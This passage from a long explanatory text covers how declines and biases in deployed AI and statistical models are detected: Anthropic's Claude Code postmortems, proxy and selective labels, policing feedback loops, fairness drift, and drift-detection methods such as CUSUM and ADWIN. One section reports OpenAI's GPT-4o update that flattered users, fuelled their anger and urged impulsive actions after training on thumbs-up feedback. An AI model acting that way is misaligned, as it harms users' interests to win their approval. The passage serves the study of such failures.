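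The corrupted output came from a configuration mistake that sometimes gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. Claude writes text by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking at random among the likely ones. The faulty word selection came from the fast approximate method Anthropic used to find the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results under certain conditions. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove what they believed was the cause and took out the workaround, which had been hiding the fault in the approximate method. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next.

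Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. Before releasing a change, its engineers normally run benchmarks and safety tests, make spot checks and try the change on a small group of users. These checks did not show the decline, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model that makes an error and then corrects it gets full marks on a benchmark that checks only the final result, but a user has to wait for the correction.

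Anthropic gives several other reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy, so a small decline did not stand out. Because the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints looked random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Only the second measure could catch misrouting, because a test on a correctly configured server would find nothing wrong.

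### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The faults of March and April 2026 were in the harness. Anthropic did not change the weights or the API, so customers who sent requests directly to the models saw no difference, but users of Claude Code and two related products did.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately. Claude Code has a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers, and at "high" it sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's evaluations of "medium" showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company accepted that trade-off and made "medium" the default. Users soon began to complain. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and after five weeks the company restored the old one.

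The deletion of earlier reasoning was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once, but the code deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of that record. The error probably also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the service could no longer reuse stored text.

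This error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for engineers to reproduce. They needed more than a week to find the cause.

The length limit was two sentences in the system prompt telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. Anthropic's engineers ran a broader set of evaluations only because users had complained about Claude Code. They removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation revealed the fault, a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

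Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible. Faults that produce error messages are much easier to deal with. When requests to a later model began to fail more often than usual on 27 November 2026, Anthropic announced a fix on its status page six minutes after its first notice (*Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2*).

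### Criticism of Anthropic's response

Many users were angrier about the company's conduct than about the faults. Beatrice Nolan writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (*Fortune*, 2026) that Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Several users described themselves as "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but told her that "a month to get this out is crummy". His team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, which nobody outside the firm has confirmed.

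The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), she analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that Claude had stopped reading files before editing them and could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Her team's software recorded when Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for permission unnecessarily. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026) reports that these events rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

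Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on the forum Hacker News) replied that part of her evidence was misleading. He said the saved files lacked the model's reasoning because Anthropic had stopped displaying it in February, but the model still reasoned as before. He also wrote that a dialog had told users about the lower effort setting. One user answered that he had learned of the new default only after the output "nosedived", and that he had lost about a day of work.

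Their dispute is not fully resolved. Laurenzo's report estimated that the depth of reasoning had fallen about 67% by late February, before any of the three faults in the postmortem. Cherny named two changes that could have contributed. One lowered the effort setting, but it came in March, too late to explain a fall in February. The other let the model decide how long to think from 9 February, and the postmortem does not list it as a fault. Since Anthropic hides the full reasoning, outsiders can't check whether the fall was real. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the symptoms Laurenzo reported as a close match for the three faults, though the postmortem does not verify all her claims.

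Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the faults had specific technical causes. In both postmortems, Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose. By its own account, though, it traded some quality for speed in March. Shorter reasoning also uses less computing power, so the change is consistent with both the stated motive and the suspected one.

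Other critics wanted earlier notice. About seven weeks passed between the first change in March and the postmortem of 23 April. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that developers most need information during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. A commenter quoted by InfoQ found it deceptive to change a system prompt without notice after publishing benchmark results that used the old one. Another warned that someone who works with Claude directly can see a drop in quality and correct it, but in an automated pipeline the drop goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

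## Learned bias: errors that lean one way

Every fault described in Anthropic's two postmortems began on or around a known date, so engineers could compare Claude's behaviour before and after it. A learned bias can be present from the first day of deployment and stay the same size for years, so there may be no earlier behaviour to compare it with.

The claims model has this kind of bias in the district where adjusters used to investigate too much. The district submits only 4% of claims but accounts for 100 of the model's 200 needless referrals each day.

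Random errors don't consistently lean one way or fall on the same people. On the other 9,600 claims, the model makes 100 needless referrals and misses 300 investigations, while all 100 of its mistakes in the district are needless referrals. A customer elsewhere who is affected by a random error will probably get a correct decision on the next claim, but a customer in the district has a one-in-four chance of a needless referral on every claim.

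Groups can have different referral rates without the model being biased. Suppose 20% of the claims from a coastal town need investigation, compared with 11% overall. A model that refers exactly those claims from the town makes no errors there. The referral rate alone can't show whether a model has found a real difference or copied an old habit. To tell which, an analyst needs correct answers from someone who doesn't share the habit.

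### Labels that measure something else

Developers often have no record of what they want to predict, so they train the model on a substitute, called a proxy label. The claims model learned from adjusters' decisions to investigate, which are a proxy for whether each claim needed investigation.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a proxy label in American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. The programmes are meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. It did not use race as an input.

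The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and compared them with the patients' later costs and health. The hospital automatically selected anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients later cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less because they received less care, so a correct forecast of costs placed a Black patient below an equally sick White patient. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in care, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes.

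The researchers estimated the effect on admissions to the programme by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since it counts only diagnosed illness. It probably understates the gap, because people with poor access to care have more undiagnosed illness. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed Black patients to be sicker at the same score.

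The researchers then trained three new models on the same inputs with different labels. For each model, they examined the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
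| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, and all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. But the share of Black patients in the group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the inputs or the training method. This was a trial, and the paper does not report results from a corrected product in use.

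Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

### Outcomes known only for selected cases

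Courts have the same problem as the lender that sees repayments only on the loans it grants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have returned for trial. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are seen only after some decisions. Selective labels can hide a model's errors, as the insurer's unexamined payments do, and can also teach a model the opposite of the truth.

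Suppose that before the insurer had a model, its adjusters investigated all 1,000 claims with missing paperwork and found that 150 were fraudulent. Another 1,000 claims had complete paperwork, and 50 of those were fraudulent. The adjusters investigated only 40 of these 1,000 claims, after suspicious phone calls, and found 30 frauds. The fraud rate among investigated claims is 15% for missing paperwork and 75% for complete paperwork. A model trained on the investigated claims, with no record of the phone calls, will predict more fraud when paperwork is complete, even though among all claims, those with complete paperwork are a third as likely to be fraudulent as those with missing paperwork.

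*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports a similar reversal in models meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm the syndrome only with an invasive test, which they give to patients they are worried about. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the test only because of something else, such as symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs can therefore have a high rate of disease.

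The researchers trained three models on patients who had had the test, to predict which would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The models reached 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. They reached only 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting death or another major cardiovascular event within 30 days among untested patients, which means that patients with lower scores tended to have more of these events.

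The two sets of scores measure different outcomes, because nobody knows which untested patients needed a stent. Patients can have a major event for reasons unrelated to a missed diagnosis, so the change of outcome may explain part of the reversal. But Schubert and colleagues also ran a simulation that used the same outcome throughout. When ECGs could not reveal 70% of the cases and doctors chose whom to test largely because of other signs, even a model with perfect estimates for tested patients scored only 0.38 among untested patients. Neither condition alone caused a reversal.

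The choice of label affected the scores here too. Models trained to recognise types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which may not change the ECG, scored 0.310.

Developers can try to correct for the selection by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. In the simulation, this failed when the weights were based only on the ECG, and worked when they also took into account the information that had led doctors to order the test. Hospitals and courts don't always record that information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range for a model's performance when the human decision-maker saw more than the records contain. To get a single figure, it must assume that the records account for the selection and that every kind of case had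 some chance of being selected.

### Predictions that shape the next training data

Retraining a model on cases it selected can increase its bias. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines software that sends police to the areas where it predicts the most crime. Officers record the incidents they discover there, and these records become the next training data.

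The researchers modelled this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. The mix of balls represents the system's estimate of where crime happens. Each day the system draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the system adds another ball of that colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix settles at a random value that depends on the starting mix and early luck, when it should settle at half and half. If one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the mix moves towards 100% for the area with the higher rate, and eventually the officer goes almost nowhere else.

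Ensign and colleagues then used data from Oakland, California. They started the urn with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in the two areas of the city with the most records. Based on estimates of drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the police, but it received 100% in the urn model. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the error, because residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. When reports and police discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula gives the first area about 60%, which is still too high.

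In 300 year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles police used, the program's allocations varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct share.

The loop arises because the system counts discoveries without allowing for how often officers looked. The proposed fix discards records in proportion to police presence. If officers go to an area 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the incidents they discover there. With this filter, both the urn and PredPol settled around the correct shares. An insurer would create the same loop if it ranked districts by the number of frauds found rather than by frauds found per claim investigated.

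All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. The model has only two areas, and the researchers doubt its assumption that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. The results show that a loop can start without any prejudice among the officers, but not how strong such loops have been in real cities.

### User approval as a training signal

User reactions can also bias a language model. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

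OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". A thumbs-up is a proxy label because it records that a user liked an answer, even if the answer was bad.

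The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please people would score well on these.

Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company's release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose the good numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

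OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days, compared with weeks for the faults in Claude Code, but many more people may have been affected. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. In that first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

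OpenAI's longer account gives no measurements of how sycophantic the model was or how much each change contributed, so outsiders can't check its explanation. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results look good. Comparing the new version with the previous one could have revealed this bias before release, but only if someone had measured sycophancy in both.

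### Error rates, calibration and matched inputs

With reliable labels, an analyst can look for bias by comparing groups. One standard is equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in each group. In every region, the model should catch the same share of the claims that need investigation and needlessly refer the same share of routine ones. Another standard is calibration, which requires a given prediction to be equally reliable for every group, so a referral should be as likely to be right in one region as in another.

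These standards can conflict. Suppose the insurer checks 1,000 claims from each of two regions:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that need investigation | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, referred by the model | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Routine claims | 800 | 900 |
| Of these, referred by the model | 80 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| Referrals that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |

The model meets equalised odds but not calibration, because a referral is much less likely to be correct in the South than in the North. To raise the share of correct referrals in the South from 47% to 67% while still catching 80 claims, the insurer would have to cut needless referrals there from 90 to 40. A routine claim would then have a 10% chance of being referred needlessly in the North and 4% in the South.

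No adjustment to the model can avoid this. Let p be the share of a region's claims that need investigation, t the share of those that the model refers, and u the share of routine claims that it refers. Then

share of referrals that are right = tp / (tp + u(1 − p))

If t and u are the same in both regions but p differs, the result must differ too, unless u is zero.

The conflict became well known through COMPAS, software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica accused the software of racial discrimination because its scores violated equalised odds. The manufacturer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated. Both could be right. Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, proved that a system can't meet both standards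 except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with equal rates of the outcome.

*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the choice between such measures a policy choice. The insurer's choice depends partly on whom each mistake harms. A needless referral delays an honest customer's payment, while a missed investigation costs the insurer money.

Loftus and colleagues point out that neither standard prevents a model from preserving a bias already in the labels. The health-care software was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness, so whether it passed the test depended on which outcome the analyst chose.

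Another method, which needs no labels, is to give the system two inputs that differ in one attribute and check whether the answers differ. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, describe an experiment on online medical advice with two patient profiles, one with a name common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other with a name common among those of African descent. If both get the same recommendation, the name is not a source of bias. An auditor can test a language model the same way by changing a name in the prompt, but has to run each version many times because the answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.

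Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few attributes are as easy to change as a name. The health-care software would have passed this kind of test. It never received a patient's race, so changing the race on a file would not have changed the score.

### Fairness that changes after launch

A system can perform equally well for different groups at launch but not later. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance drift that differs between groups. Changes in the data can cause it, and so can updates meant to repair the model.

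Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for fairness drift in 1.74 million surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They trained models on cases from 2013 to predict three outcomes within 30 days of surgery: death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by race and by sex. They left one version of each model unchanged. Software adjusted the other whenever its predicted risks moved too far from the actual rates among all patients. It adjusted the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

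In the unadjusted models, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. The adjustments brought the gap back to roughly its original size for readmission and slowed its growth for death, but had no measurable effect on the trend for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost more accuracy for Black patients than for White patients. Adjusting it improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap between them.

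The results for calibration were different. The unadjusted pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, so the gap between the sexes narrowed. Adjusting the model improved the predictions more for men and left a wider gap in later years than making no adjustment. Because men made up 91% of the cases, a correction fitted to all patients mainly corrected the predictions for men.

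Which group the readmission model served better depended on the measure. At the start, the model was correct about 10 percentage points more often for women than for men. But among patients who returned to hospital, the share it identified was 14 percentage points lower for women. Fewer women were readmitted, so the model could be right about most women while missing many who needed attention.

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter threshold than usual. They also built their own models, based on the structure of a well-known surgical risk calculator, so the results don't show how that calculator performed. Still, the study shows that an update can improve a model for patients as a whole while widening the gap between two groups.

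### The cost of checking a small group

Checking each group separately takes far more labels than checking the whole population. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the insurer needs about 383 labels. At 100 audited claims a day, collecting them takes four days.

Now suppose the rise affects only a group that makes up 5% of claims. A random daily audit of 100 claims includes about five from this group. To collect 383 labels from the group, the insurer has to audit about 7,660 claims, which takes 77 days. The group, with 500 claims a day, has 15 extra errors a day, or about 1,150 over that time.

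Checking the overlap between two groups takes even more labels. If a tenth of this group is over 75, the insurer needs 76,600 random labels, or more than two years of audits, to check those customers separately. Even with 1.74 million cases, Davis and colleagues had too few patients in each quarter to compare races other than Black and White.

The insurer can save time by auditing more claims from the 5% group. If it draws all 100 daily audits from that group, it has enough labels in four days, but it checks no other claims during that time. It could instead divide the audits between groups and correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall error rate. Either way, it must know which claims belong to the group, and many organisations do not record attributes such as race.

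Detecting a large bias takes far fewer labels. Fewer than 20 correctly labelled files would probably reveal the 25% error rate in the overzealous district, and the daily audit could have supplied that many files within a week of launch. But the auditors share the adjusters' old habit, so a larger audit by the same people would only repeat the mistake. The insurer needs someone from outside the claims office to judge those files without seeing the original decisions.

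## Detecting decline once the correct answers arrive

Once auditors have checked a claim, the insurer knows whether the model sorted it correctly. Software can record a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, and raise an alarm when the 1s become too frequent. Bayram and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on detectors that track a model's performance in this way. These detectors don't raise alarms over harmless changes in the data, but they need the correct answers soon after the predictions.

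A harmless change in a model's inputs can be as large as a harmful one. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, applied a model of Californians' incomes, built on US census data, to Washington DC and South Dakota. The inputs changed by similar amounts in both places, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

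### How many labels an alarm needs

If the claims model's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, the auditors find an average of eight errors a day instead of five. But even at 5%, they find eight or more on about one day in eight, so the insurer can't conclude much from one day's count.

Suppose it collects n labels and raises an alarm if the observed error rate is above some level c. It wants a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is still 5%, and an 80% chance of an alarm (the test's power) if the true rate is 8%. The observed rate roughly follows a bell curve around the true rate p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, and 80% lie above a point 0.842 standard deviations below it. So c has to satisfy two equations:

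c = 0.05 + 1.645 √(0.05 × 0.95 / n)

c = 0.08 − 0.842 √(0.08 × 0.92 / n)

Setting the right-hand sides equal gives

√n = (1.645 × 0.2179 + 0.842 × 0.2713) / 0.03 = 19.56

and n = 383. The insurer should raise an alarm if at least 27 of the 383 claims are wrong. At 100 audits a day it has the labels in about four days, and in that time the model makes about 1,200 extra errors.

The same calculation for other cases shows what a more cautious alarm costs:

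| Rise in the error rate | Chance of a false alarm | Labels needed | Days, at 100 a day | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 8% | 20% | 189 | about 2 | about 600 |
| 5% to 8% | 5% | 383 | about 4 | about 1,200 |
| 5% to 8% | 1% | 601 | about 6 | about 1,800 |
| 5% to 10% | 5% | 150 | about 1.5 | about 750 |
| 5% to 6% | 5% | 3,118 | about 31 | about 3,100 |

A more sensitive alarm has a shorter detection delay, the time from the start of a fault to the alarm, and more false alarms. No choice of c avoids this; only more labels do. The last two rows are less obvious. The rise to 6% does a fifth as much damage per day as the rise to 10%, but it goes on for so much longer that the total is about four times as large. (Checking a small group separately has the same problem, since the labels for it arrive slowly.)

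The table is also a little optimistic because it assumes that every label in the batch comes from after the change. If a fault begins halfway through a batch, the earlier, normal results dilute it. An insurer that repeats the 383-label test on one batch after another will also have a false alarm about every 80 days, even if nothing changes.

### CUSUM

Many detectors update a running figure after each result or each day, so they don't have to wait for a batch to fill. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and adds up excess errors. For the insurer's daily audits it works like this:

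1. Start with g = 0.
2. Each day, take the number of errors e, subtract the five that are normal, and subtract an allowance k for harmless variation. Add the result to g.
3. If g has fallen below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If g is above a threshold h, raise an alarm and start again.

In symbols, g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − 5 − k). A sensible k is half the rise that the insurer wants to catch, here 1.5. In the following invented series, the true error rate is 5% for six days and 8% from day 7:

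| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 audits | 5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

With h = 10, the alarm comes on day 13, after seven days of the fault and about 2,100 extra errors. With h = 5, it comes on day 9, after about 900 extra errors. With h = 3, there is a false alarm on day 4 because two bad audits happened to come in a row.

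CUSUM works best when the error rate rises by about the amount the operator planned for and stays there. One bad day has little effect, because good days afterwards bring g back to zero. But if the error rate rose only to 6%, g would tend to fall by half a point a day, and an alarm would come only by chance. Gama and colleagues note that a smaller allowance speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. They also describe the Page–Hinkley test, a variant that compares each result with the average so far, so the operator doesn't have to know the normal level in advance.

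### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a detector that works out the normal level for itself. After each label i, it does the following:

1. Calculate p_i, the share of wrong answers since monitoring began, and its standard deviation s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
2. If p_i + s_i is the lowest value so far, store the two numbers as p_min and s_min.
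3. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2 s_min, issue a warning.
4. If it reaches p_min + 3 s_min, raise an alarm.

After 1,000 labels at a 5% error rate, s_min is about 0.7 percentage points and the alarm level is about 7.1%. A jump to 20% would set off the alarm in about a day. A rise to 8% would take about ten days to set it off, if the counts exactly matched their averages. After 10,000 normal labels the alarm level falls to 5.7%, but the same rise to 8% takes about 17 days to detect, because p_i averages over the whole history and each new error moves it very little. The method therefore suits sudden, large changes, especially soon after a restart, but is a poor choice for detecting a small decline in a system that has run well for a long time.

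### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare the user from guessing how fast things change. Their algorithm, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and chooses its length from the data:

1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Try every way of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, provided both are large enough.
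3. Compare the error rates of the two parts. If they differ by more than ε, report a change and drop old results.
4. Repeat until no cut shows a difference that large.

The limit ε comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. With n = n₀ + n₁ and a chosen false-alarm level δ,

ε = √( ½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) )

(Gama and colleagues' survey has ¼ instead of ½, which is too small for the inequality to guarantee the false-alarm level.) ADWIN stores summaries of the results instead of every result, so its memory use grows only logarithmically with the window's length.

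The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so ADWIN suits gradual and incremental change of unknown speed. It also detects improvements. But it needs many labels to detect small changes. With δ = 0.05 and two equal parts, a difference of 25 percentage points requires about 163 labels in each part, and the difference between 5% and 8% requires about 16,400 in each. Collecting 16,400 labels takes under two days if every claim gets a label, and 164 days at 100 audits a day. The formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for results that vary as much as fair coin flips. Errors at a rate of 5% vary much less, so a limit based on their measured variance would be tighter.

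### Tests that stay valid at every look

ADWIN's false-alarm guarantee applies to each step separately, so over a year the chance of at least one false alarm can be far above δ. Repeating any ordinary test causes the same problem. If the insurer ran a fresh test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day, the chance of a false alarm within 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm about a perfectly stable model if it is repeated without end, which *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls the "fundamental trap" of monitoring.

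*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of repeated testing in a common industrial setup, in which one language model (the judge) scores another's answers. Each time a new score arrived, the monitor repeated a standard test on the most recent scores, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. It raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among all the planned tests, so that each test has a much stricter threshold. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that this makes real decline harder to detect than necessary, because successive tests share most of their data and the correction doesn't account for the overlap.

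A better method works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 5%. Begin with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.6 for every wrong answer and by 0.968 for every right one. If the error rate really is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1, so the bets make no profit in the long run. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however often the insurer looks. If the error rate is 8%, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 0.0081 per label, and the stake reaches 20 after roughly

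ln(20) / 0.0081 ≈ 370 labels

That is about as many as the one-off test needed, but here the insurer can check the result after every claim. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies the same formula to a more obvious change, with a growth rate of 0.05 and a 1% false-alarm limit, and finds that detection takes about 92 observations.

This method is slower to detect a fault that appears later, because after 1,000 normal labels the stake has typically shrunk to about a thousandth and must first recover. The insurer can prevent this by topping the stake up to 1 whenever it falls below. In logarithms, that rule is CUSUM again. The guarantee is then weaker, because repeated fresh starts will produce a false alarm sooner or later, and the mathematics limits only how often. To guarantee an average of at least a year (36,500 labels) between false alarms, the insurer has to wait for the stake to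 reach 36,500, which takes about 1,300 labels, or 13 days, after a rise to 8%. False alarms would be rarer than the guarantee implies, so the insurer could choose a lower threshold if it had tested one on stable data.

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply such methods to deployed models. They first use labelled cases from before deployment to calculate an upper limit on the model's original error rate. After each new label, they update a lower limit on its current error rate, designed to stay valid however often they check it. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the operator's chosen tolerance. In one test, they fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down set off the alarm consistently, though it was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

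The method can be slow for two reasons. First, it allows for uncertainty in the original error rate. In one of the paper's simulations, a sample of 1,000 earlier cases left enough uncertainty to add about 2.5 percentage points to that rate. With the same margin, the insurer would have to show that errors exceeded 7.5% plus any tolerance, so a rise to 8% would take a very long time to confirm. Second, when the error rate can vary over time, the method tracks the average since monitoring began. If a model gets 5% of claims wrong for 100 days and then 8%, its average takes another 50 days to pass 6%, even if every claim has a label.

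*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting tests to track the current error rate instead of the average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracks the average but gets more information from each true label. It has another model guess the correct answers for many unlabelled cases, then uses the few true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the guesses imply that 7% of all the day's claims are wrong, and 6% of the audited ones. If the auditors found only 5% of the audited claims wrong, the corrected estimate is 7% + (5% − 6%) = 6%. This corrects the bias even when the guesses are poor, though the estimate is steadier when they are accurate.

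The new method raised the alarm only modestly sooner. Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raised the alarm at about step 530. The new method did so at about step 500, or about step 450 with the best of the models that supplied guesses. Zhang and colleagues' tests also allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 25% by default, far more than most operators would accept.

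An operator can also save labels by auditing a few cases in normal times and many once the results look suspicious. Cao proves that if the operator chooses when to audit only from earlier audit results, and normally labels a fraction b of cases, the worst-case delay includes a wait of about 1/b cases on top of the time needed to gather evidence. For the insurer, which audits 1% of 10,000 claims a day, the wait is about 100 claims, a small part of one day's volume. A clinic that audits at the same rate but sees ten patients a day would wait about ten days. Letting unusual inputs trigger extra audits removes the wait when the fault shows in the inputs, but in Cao's experiments, a harmless change in the inputs could trigger audits of almost every case.

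### Labels that arrive months late

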